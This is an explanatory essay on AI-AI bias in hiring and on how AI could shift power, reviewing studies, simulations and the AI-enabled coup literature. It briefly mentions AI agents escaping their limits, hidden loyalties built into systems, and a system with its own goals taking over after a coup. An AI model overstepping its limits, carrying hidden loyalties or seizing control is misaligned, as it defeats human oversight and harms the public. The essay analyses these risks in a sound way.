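Many job applicants now use language models to write their applications, and employers use language models to sort them. If the sorting models prefer text that models wrote, applicants who write their own will lose out to equally good applicants who used a model.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B prefer AI-written work. Each model wrote descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and plot summaries for 250 films. Each model then had to recommend one of two products, papers or films, which were in fact the same item, presented once with a human's text and once with a model's. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models often pick whichever option comes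 first.

For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a plain list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract and had to write one of about the original length, because otherwise they wrote two or three times as much. For films, they got only the title and year, so their summaries may have included facts that the human-written ones from Wikipedia left out.

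A model might choose model-written text because it is better. Laurito and colleagues therefore asked 13 research assistants to make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. They count models as biased only to the extent that they chose model-written texts more often than the humans did.

| Item | Model that wrote the text | How often people chose it | How often models chose it | Gap in points |
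|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap is very large for products and much smaller for papers and films. The human figures are the weakest part of the study, because only six assistants judged each kind of item, and they could say that they had no preference. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), included these no-preference answers in the total but dropped the models' unclear answers. Leaving out the no-preference answers raises the human figure for GPT-3.5's product descriptions in that version from 29% to 34%. If the later figures use the same method, the real gaps are a little smaller than the table shows, but most of the gap for products would remain.

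The earlier version called the result for papers inconclusive because models may just write better abstracts. That caution still seems right for papers and films.

### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) ran a similar test in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Nine models each used the rest of the résumé to write a new version of the opening summary, in which applicants briefly describe themselves. Each model then picked the stronger candidate by comparing only its own summary with the human one. These summaries are a small part of what a recruiter would read, and half of the human ones had 50 words or fewer.

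The researchers wanted to measure self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. They adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and other features of the writing, and calculated how much more often the model would still choose its own summary:

bias = (odds − 1) / (odds + 1)

At odds of about ten to one, GPT-4o would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a gap of 82 percentage points. Six of the nine models had gaps between 67 and 82 points. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and 12 points, and the smallest showed no preference for its own text.

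These figures come from the latest version of the paper, dated June 2026. In a version from October 2025, Xu and colleagues gave a range of 68% to 92%, so the size of the effect probably depends on details of the analysis.

### Who gets shortlisted

A choice between two summaries of the same person exaggerates the effect of style, because there is little else to choose by. Xu and colleagues therefore also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run they entered five people twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with a summary written by the model doing the selection. The model chose four of the ten entries. An unbiased model would on average choose two of each kind. Depending on the occupation, applicants with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields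 such as agriculture.

"60% more likely" could mean that one group's chance is 1.6 times the other's (49% and 31%) or that it is 60 percentage points higher (70% and 10%). The paper's other measures of bias are differences in percentage points, but the calculations below use the first reading, which gives the smaller effect.

Suppose that all 1,000 applicants for the employer's jobs are equally qualified and that 500 of them use the employer's model to write their applications. With no bias, each half gets about 25 of the 50 places on the shortlist. With a 23% advantage, the users get about 28 places and the others 22. With a 60% advantage, they get 31 and 19. (If the larger reading is right and the ratio of seven to one carried over, they would get 44 and 6.)

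The advantage also depends on how many applicants use the model. The table assumes that using it raises an applicant's chance by 60% compared with not using it.

| Applicants who use the model | Chance for each user | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.0% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| 900 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | – |

The first applicants to use the model gain a lot, and each of the others loses very little. Once nearly everyone uses it, it hardly helps, but the few who don't use it have seen their chance of being selected fall by about a third. Some of them may be unable to pay for a good model, and others may have believed an employer who asked them to use their own words.

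Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to the best models a "gate tax". If all 1,000 applicants paid $20 for a subscription, the company selling it would receive $20,000, and the applicants would have the same chances as if nobody had subscribed. Many chatbots are free, however, so the size of this tax depends on whether the free ones write well enough.

Laurito and colleagues suggest that part of the bias could come from signs of class, ethnicity or nationality in human writing, which a model's prose would usually lack. If so, people who already face discrimination would lose most by writing for themselves and gain most from using a model. The experiments can't show whether this is the case.

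### Does it have to be the employer's model?

If every model favours its own writing, applicants need to find out which model the employer uses. If models also favour one another's writing, applicants can use any good model, and no single vendor gains much control over who gets hired.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used Laurito and colleagues' data to separate these possibilities. The same five models did the writing and the choosing, so each kind of item gives a table of 25 results, five of which show a model judging its own text. Żatuchin's measure is

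own-model premium = average of the 5 own-text results − average of the other 20

Each of the five models appears once as writer and once as judge, so the measure isn't distorted if one model writes especially well or another chooses model-written text especially often. For products, models chose their own texts over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' texts 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points for their own. The premium was −1.0 points for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 for all three together.

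To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin paired the writers with the judges in all 120 possible ways and calculated the premium each time as if each writer and its paired judge were the same model. Seventeen of the 120 pairings gave a combined premium at least as large as the real one, so the real premium could easily be chance. A true premium of 5 points would very probably have shown up. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which has a commercial interest in whether one text can score well with every model, but the data are public and anyone can check the calculation.

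The résumé study had similar results. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with other models' and adjusted for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points. GPT-4o had no clear preference between its own and Llama 3.3's, and it favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by about 18 points. When quality was measured by people's judgements, none of the three models showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's. So somebody applying to an employer that used GPT-4o might have done best with another company's model. The simulated shortlists didn't test this, because they compared the employer's model only with human writing.

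A vendor might still gain a little. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues in which models favoured text from other models in the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. If that held for job applications, a company that sells screening software to employers could truthfully advertise its writing assistant to applicants as the better choice.

### Better writing, familiar style or position in the list?

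The simplest explanation that doesn't involve bias is that models write better summaries than most people do. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which found that giving jobseekers software to help write their résumés improved the writing and led to more of them being hired. This is the closest thing here to evidence from real hiring, but a biased model needn't be the reason more of them were hired.

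The résumé experiment also gave the models' summaries an advantage in content. In one of the paper's samples, the human summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4o's mentions a degree, two languages and several past jobs, all from further down the résumé. The model choosing between the summaries was not given the rest of the résumé, so it was reasonable for it to prefer the summary with more facts.

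Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the models only to polish the human summaries, without adding or removing anything. Their results imply that self-preference then fell from 82 points to about 49 for GPT-4o, and from 79 to about 69 for Llama 3.3. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from content, at least for GPT-4o, but a large preference remained when the facts were the same. The researchers also compared three models with human judges. These models tended to choose their own summaries even when people thought the human ones were better, though only three people judged each type of comparison.

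Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer a similar objection to the experiments with products, papers and films. They point out that the human texts weren't amateur work, since sellers often hire professionals and academics take trouble over their abstracts. They add that if model-written text is "better" only at getting other models to choose it, that is the problem they are worried about. This reply is fair for products, where people mostly preferred the human text, but less convincing for papers, where people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts.

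Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Language models work by predicting text, and research reviewed by Żatuchin found that they give higher scores to text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. Another study in the review found that rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. Familiarity would explain why models favour one another's writing, since most of them have learned to write similarly. It would also mean that a model can favour its own text without recognising it. Two studies in Żatuchin's review found that models could not consistently identify their own text, though Xu and colleagues think recognition plays a part.

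A bias towards one position in the list can't explain the preference, because when each text comes first equally often, that bias makes the preference look smaller. Suppose a model picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. It then chooses the model-written text 40% + 18% = 58% of the time, although it prefers that text 90% of the time when content decides the choice. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, models chose the first option between 11% and 92% of the time.

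An applicant's place in the list can matter a lot, since an employer may run the list only once. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that when models compared résumés, the effects of position were mostly stronger than gender bias and changed with the quality of the candidates. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured the first of two candidates when both were very strong and the second when they were weaker.

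### Newer models and attempts at correction

All the models in the two main experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 studies in Żatuchin's review mostly test how models judge answers rather than job applications, and their results are mixed. Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. Guey and Bougault found no self-preference in four families of models, though their test could have missed an effect of up to 13 points. Roytburg and colleagues rechecked earlier reports of self-preference and could confirm only about half of them.

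These results weaken the claim that models favour *their own* work, but are less informative about whether models favour AI-written work in general. On that question, Żatuchin cites research on which web pages AI search tools prefer. Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about 80% of their preferences, which suggests that text written to suit one would usually suit the others.

Xu and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This reduced Llama 3.3's self-preference from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek-V3's only from 72 to 60. An employer could add the instruction quickly, but would have to test whether it worked on the model it uses.

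The other was to let three models vote: the original one and two small ones with little or no self-preference. This brought all three scores down to between 23 and 30 points. But the small models may have helped mainly by choosing almost at random. Suppose the two extra voters toss coins. Half the time they disagree with each other and the original model decides. The rest of the time they agree and decide the result, and they are as likely to pick the human summary as the other one. This would halve the original bias, from 82 points to 41, even though no model judged the applicants any better. The features that Xu and colleagues measured explained almost none of the smallest model's choices, as would be expected if it chose at random. The paper doesn't report whether the vote picked better candidates.

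Employers could also avoid the problem by replacing the personal summary, where style matters most, with a form that asks for dates, qualifications and examples of past work. The form would leave less room for polished prose, although applicants could still get help with the examples.

Competition might push employers to fix the bias, since a company that hires for style over skill should do worse than its rivals. Laurito and colleagues mention this argument, which comes from the economist Gary Becker, but also cite later theories in which bias can survive because markets are imperfect. Bias seems likely to survive in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how good the people it rejected were. If the bias lasts, it will begin to meet the conditions under which a biased decision changes who has power.

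### Could AI agents gain from it?

Laurito and colleagues describe their finding as potential discrimination against humans as a class. That description is misleading for hiring, because everyone on the shortlist is human and anyone with a good model can use it to gain the same advantage. It would fit better if AI agents competed with people for work.

Suppose a translator and an AI agent both offer to translate a manual, and the customer has a model choose between their offers. If the model prefers the agent's prose, the agent gets the contract. But the translator could also use a model to write her offer, so the bias would exclude her only if she couldn't use the best writing models. Laurito and colleagues describe what they call a speculative scenario, where companies keep such models for their own agents, and these agents increasingly do business with one another.

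Even then, the customer's money would go to the company that owns the agent, so power would move from the translator to other people. The agent itself would gain power only if it escaped the company's effective control. A preference for AI-written text wouldn't cause that, though it could give the agent access to more money.

Agents would depend less on restricted access if models favoured AI suppliers for being AI, however their offers were worded. There is some evidence that models favour AI as a topic. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that giving a job an AI-related title, with nothing else changed, raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. When people asked for advice on investments, studies, careers or start-ups, models usually ranked AI first if they mentioned it.

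Choosing whom to rely on is closer to the translator's situation. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they had to bet on one to make a prediction, they tended to choose the algorithm, even if the human had the better record. Smaller models were more likely to do this. Such a model might tell a customer that it trusts the translator more, but still hire the agent.

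## Can one shift of power bring about the other?

When an AI agent takes a translator's work, the agent's owner gains at first, but she could later lose power to the agent if she came to depend on it and could no longer stop it. In the opposite order, AI could first make many people's work unnecessary, and a few others could then gain power over them. Researchers have observed a few steps in these two sequences and modelled others, but most are still conjecture.

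### From a small group to its machines

In *The Society of Algorithms* (2021), the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the people who gain most from algorithms the "coding elite". As Chan and colleagues describe it, this group includes software developers, technology executives, investors and professors of computer science, who often move easily between these roles. They control the algorithms behind much of digital life and use that control to influence politics for their own benefit. The category is so broad that it includes both a junior programmer and a billionaire investor, though only the investor has much say in what a company builds.

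Chan and colleagues expect more capable agents to strengthen this group. Adding computing power and data is a fairly reliable way to build such agents, and large companies have the most of both. Industry had already produced most of the large-scale results in machine learning in the years before they wrote. They also predict that agents could take on work that algorithms couldn't do in 2023, such as running a business or setting national economic policy, which would extend their owners' influence.

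An early lead may also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is ahead of everyone else on the same path of economic growth. If output doubles every year, a group with a one-year lead always produces twice as much as its rival. But if growth speeds up, and output doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, the same lead means the group produces twice as much as its rival, then three times as much, then four. The group could try to make its advantage permanent by filing huge numbers of patents, or by shaping regulation while it still has the influence. Nobody has observed AI producing growth of this kind.

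So far, only people have gained power. Machines may gain some if those people then remove the checks on themselves. A chief executive with 1,000 employees can't easily do something outrageous, because some of them will object, resign or talk to a journalist. If she replaces 950 of them with AI agents, fewer people can stop her, and there are also fewer who might notice when an agent does something she doesn't want.

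This link is conjecture, although there is some evidence about its parts. Sahoo's simulations, in which officials gradually lose the skills to take decisions back, model the last step for governments. Leading AI companies have delegated a great deal of their own work to AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic failed to keep agents within their limits in 2026. However, nobody has shown that the concentration of power caused these failures. A dominant company might be more careful than ten small ones, because no competitor is forcing it to hurry. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that rivalry between armies could push each to develop agents unsafely.

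### Small harms that add up

Harm to particular groups of people could also weaken society as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, this happens in one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system using the world's resources for its own goal. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, until an event that a healthy society would have survived causes a collapse.

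Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to follow a disturbance through four stages. The disturbance starts small, spreads through connected systems, grows as each failure causes others, and pushes the systems past a threshold. For example, a government might increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance until democratic institutions no longer work properly.

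She illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems do their own maintenance. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids. People could manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to solve.

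Such harms accumulate when people repair them more slowly than they occur. For example, a society might start with a reserve of 100 units of trust, savings and working institutions. If disruptions use up 10 units a year and people restore 8, the reserve falls to 30 after 35 years. At the start, the society could have withstood a crisis that used up 35 units, but by then the same crisis would exhaust the reserve. If people restore all 10 units each year, the reserve does not shrink.

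Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only make matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process answers some of this complaint by allowing for partial recoveries, but she assumes the overall decline. The diagram has no units of time, and she leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and it only partly supports the idea that a shift of power between people can lead to a shift from people to machines. A collapse would take power away from people without necessarily giving any to AI systems, which also need working power stations. Kasirzadeh lists discrimination among AI's social risks, but not among the threats that give the scenario its name: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Biased decisions could still contribute, for instance if parents who unfairly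 lose their benefits stop trusting the government.

### Who loses bargaining power first?

A shift of power from people to machines can also shift power between people. When AI replaces human work, as in gradual disempowerment, people who live on wages lose influence, while people with shares or property have other income and may own some of the machines.

A hypothetical warehouse has 200 workers. If they all went on strike, the company would lose $100,000 a day. The pay rise they want would cost $500,000 a year, so a five-day strike would cost the company as much as a year of the pay rise. If robots took over 80% of the work and 40 workers remained, a strike would cost $20,000 a day and the pay rise $100,000 a year, so five days of striking would still match a year of the pay rise. The 40 workers would therefore keep their bargaining power until robots could do the remaining work at a similar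 cost, but the 160 people who lost their jobs would have none at the warehouse. The company's shareholders might earn more throughout.

The poorest workers won't necessarily lose first. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2025) cites reporting that automation by AI affects low-income workers most, whereas Kasirzadeh expects a particularly strong effect on mid-skill service jobs. A language model can do some of an accountant's work but can't unblock a drain, so for a time a plumber with no savings might have more bargaining power than an accountant with a pension. But once AI can do both jobs, the accountant's pension will give her more room to refuse bad terms.

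### Seizing power with fewer people

Rulers need cooperation as well as labour. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a very small group to seize a country, because the group would no longer need the help of many soldiers and officials. If a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real plotters influence one another.

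Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would make such a coup easier. AI systems that replace staff might be loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use their company's next system without restrictions before anyone outside has seen it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that plotters could take over an automated army through a secret way into its software, instructions from an insider or a cyberattack.

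The scenario is conjecture. It assumes that AI systems can organise a coup and that an army or government has already given them important work. Rival companies and other branches of government might also have AI systems capable of resisting. To make this more likely, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies access to advanced capabilities and auditing systems for hidden loyalties.

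Making AI obedient wouldn't solve this problem. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can misuse a system that works exactly as intended. A system that always follows its owner's orders is less likely to seize power for itself, but more useful to an owner who wants to seize it.

A coup of this kind might still help machines to take power later. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control them, so a system with goals of its own would have a good opportunity to take over. The reader accepts that if the systems handed power to the person who gave the orders, this would be some evidence that they obey people. But the evidence would come only after that person had taken the risk on everyone's behalf.

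### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China, a state that was already authoritarian. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues studied local governments that bought facial-recognition technology, which police can use to identify people in a crowd. They found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database built from news reports, and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

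Purchases of facial recognition rose significantly in the three months after unrest in an area. To test whether the technology then reduced protest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects how likely protest is but is outside local governments' control. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because governments bought more of it where they expected unrest. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less additional unrest than elsewhere.

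Public spending on political control also strengthened the industry that won the contracts. In the two years after receiving one, a company produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers.

Kulveit and colleagues later warned that AI could weaken protest as a check on the state by letting governments predict unrest and stop it early. Beraja and colleagues' results are consistent with part of that warning, but the evidence that protest weakened is indirect. The places that bought most might have differed in other ways that made protest less sensitive to the weather, although the researchers adjusted for differences such as wealth. News reports also miss many protests in a country with censorship. If the authorities in heavily monitored places were also better at suppressing news, some of the apparent decline in protest could be a decline in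 reporting.

The study found that AI strengthened a government's power over its citizens, and that government contracts strengthened AI companies. It doesn't show whether people who lose their jobs to machines then lose political influence, because the protesters hadn't lost their jobs that way. It also leaves open whether AI could turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Power moved between people in this case, since officials chose to buy the systems and police used them.

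### Two ways to keep count

Kim and colleagues propose an index that would track how AI changes power between four groups: governments, the technology sector, academia and civil society. For each pair of groups, it would describe

- what resources one group has,
- how it can use them,
- which actions of the other group it can affect,
- how much it changes the chance of each action,
- what it costs the first group to exert influence, and
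- what it costs the second group to comply.

Dahl measures power by the change in probability. A's power over B may differ from B's power over A, so four groups have 12 relationships, and the index needs at least 72 entries. Kim and colleagues doubt that adding all the entries into a single number would make sense. They suggest that experts from all four groups anonymously answer several rounds of questions until they agree on what to measure and how.

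Kim and colleagues' definition of power counts only effects in the direction the powerful party wants. But one of their examples of the technology sector's power is a chatbot that leads somebody to harm himself, which presumably no company wants. The index would have to leave out such cases or use a wider definition. They also cite falling hardware costs, private investment and the wide availability of capable models as evidence that the technology sector is gaining most. Investment supports this conclusion, but cheap hardware and available models could also help a university or a charity.

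The index deliberately leaves out any power that algorithms might have. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) includes it, treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. It distinguishes economic power, physical power, power over information, power over the stories people tell about that information, and authority that others accept as legitimate.

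Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider an AI system an actor if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. Lazar's test instead asks whether anybody controls the system. When a fraud detector freezes a customer's account, she can't easily override it, but her bank can. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give this as an example of an actor making a decision, while on Lazar's test the power may belong entirely to the bank.

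The two methods would therefore record the same events differently. Imagine that a city's police buy facial recognition after a protest.

| What happens | Disparity index | Digital Gorilla model |
|---|---|---|
| Police identify more protesters | Government gains power over civil society | The state gains power over people |
| Police come to depend on the supplier | The technology sector gains power over government | Enterprises gain power over the state |
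| Officers arrest anyone the system matches, without checking | No power for the system itself | AI may gain power over people |
| Citizens win a ban | Civil society has power over government | People have a working check on the state |

The index could completely miss a shift of power to machines, while the Digital Gorilla model could indicate one where a company or police force still has full control. The model's examples of AI's power over enterprises and people include setting prices and replacing workers, both of which are usually a company's choice. To avoid mistaking an owner's power for an AI system's, an investigator would have to test whether the owner can direct, correct and stop the system.

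Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would also watch for signs that society needs to step in, such as a rise in market concentration, repeated failure of the same check, or complaints from the people affected. One of their cases shows a check working. In 2020, the British government set exam grades with an algorithm that lowered the grades of many students from disadvantaged schools. Public anger forced the government to return to teachers' assessments, which ended the algorithm's large influence over students' futures.

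Neither proposal has produced measurements yet. As they stand, both would miss most of the inequality that biased systems create. Kim and colleagues put marginalised and privileged communities in the same group, civil society, and the Digital Gorilla model has a single category for people. If an employer's model moved five interviews from older applicants to younger ones, neither method would show any change. Kim and colleagues accept that their groups aren't uniform and that the final index could divide them further.

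### Do warnings about AI takeover distract from discrimination?

Some critics think the two claims about power compete. A *Nature* editorial, *Stop Talking About Tomorrow's AI Doomsday When AI Poses Risks Today* (2023), argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for AI and lets technology executives dominate the debate about rules. Kasirzadeh describes how sharply some people separate the two subjects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning who left Google to warn about AI, said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

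The argument is that a threat to all of humanity is more dramatic than a biased résumé screener, so it takes more of the limited attention of the public, funders and legislators, and people who face discrimination now get less help. Companies may benefit, because warnings about future systems don't require them to change the products they sell today.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the step about public attention. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described harms it causes now, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall,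 participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which hearing about one danger makes people forget the other. Years of news coverage could have a different effect, because participants saw only a few headlines in one session. The experiments also measured the opinions of the public, who don't decide which research gets funded or which bills a parliament debates.

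A person can worry more about one problem without worrying less about another, but a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. If a foundation has $10 million for research on AI and raises its spending on takeover from $2 million to $5 million, it has $3 million less for everything else. But interest in takeover might also attract new money. If the total rises to $30 million and research on discrimination gets half of it instead of 80%, its budget still grows from $8 million to $15 million.

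To test the claim about funding, researchers would need to follow grants over several years and estimate what funders would have supported without the warnings. For law, they could look at how much time committees spend on each subject, which bills pass, and whether regulators enforce existing rules against discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't provide this evidence, and the critics' argument doesn't.

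Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis holds that surveillance, manipulation and economic disruption can add up to a catastrophe. If this is right, reducing them now also protects people later. But a city could remove all bias from its hiring software without making it any easier to stop an AI agent that has escaped its limits.

Some remedies for one problem could make the other worse. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could slow the development of agents by tracking who uses large amounts of computing power, but they admit that this creates serious privacy risks. They also mention that keeping advanced military agents within a small group of users may be easier than banning them. That might leave fewer dangerous systems, but the few who kept them would have more power over everyone else. Sharing advanced capabilities among independent bodies, as Davidson and colleagues propose,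 would make a coup harder, but each additional body would also have to keep its systems under control.
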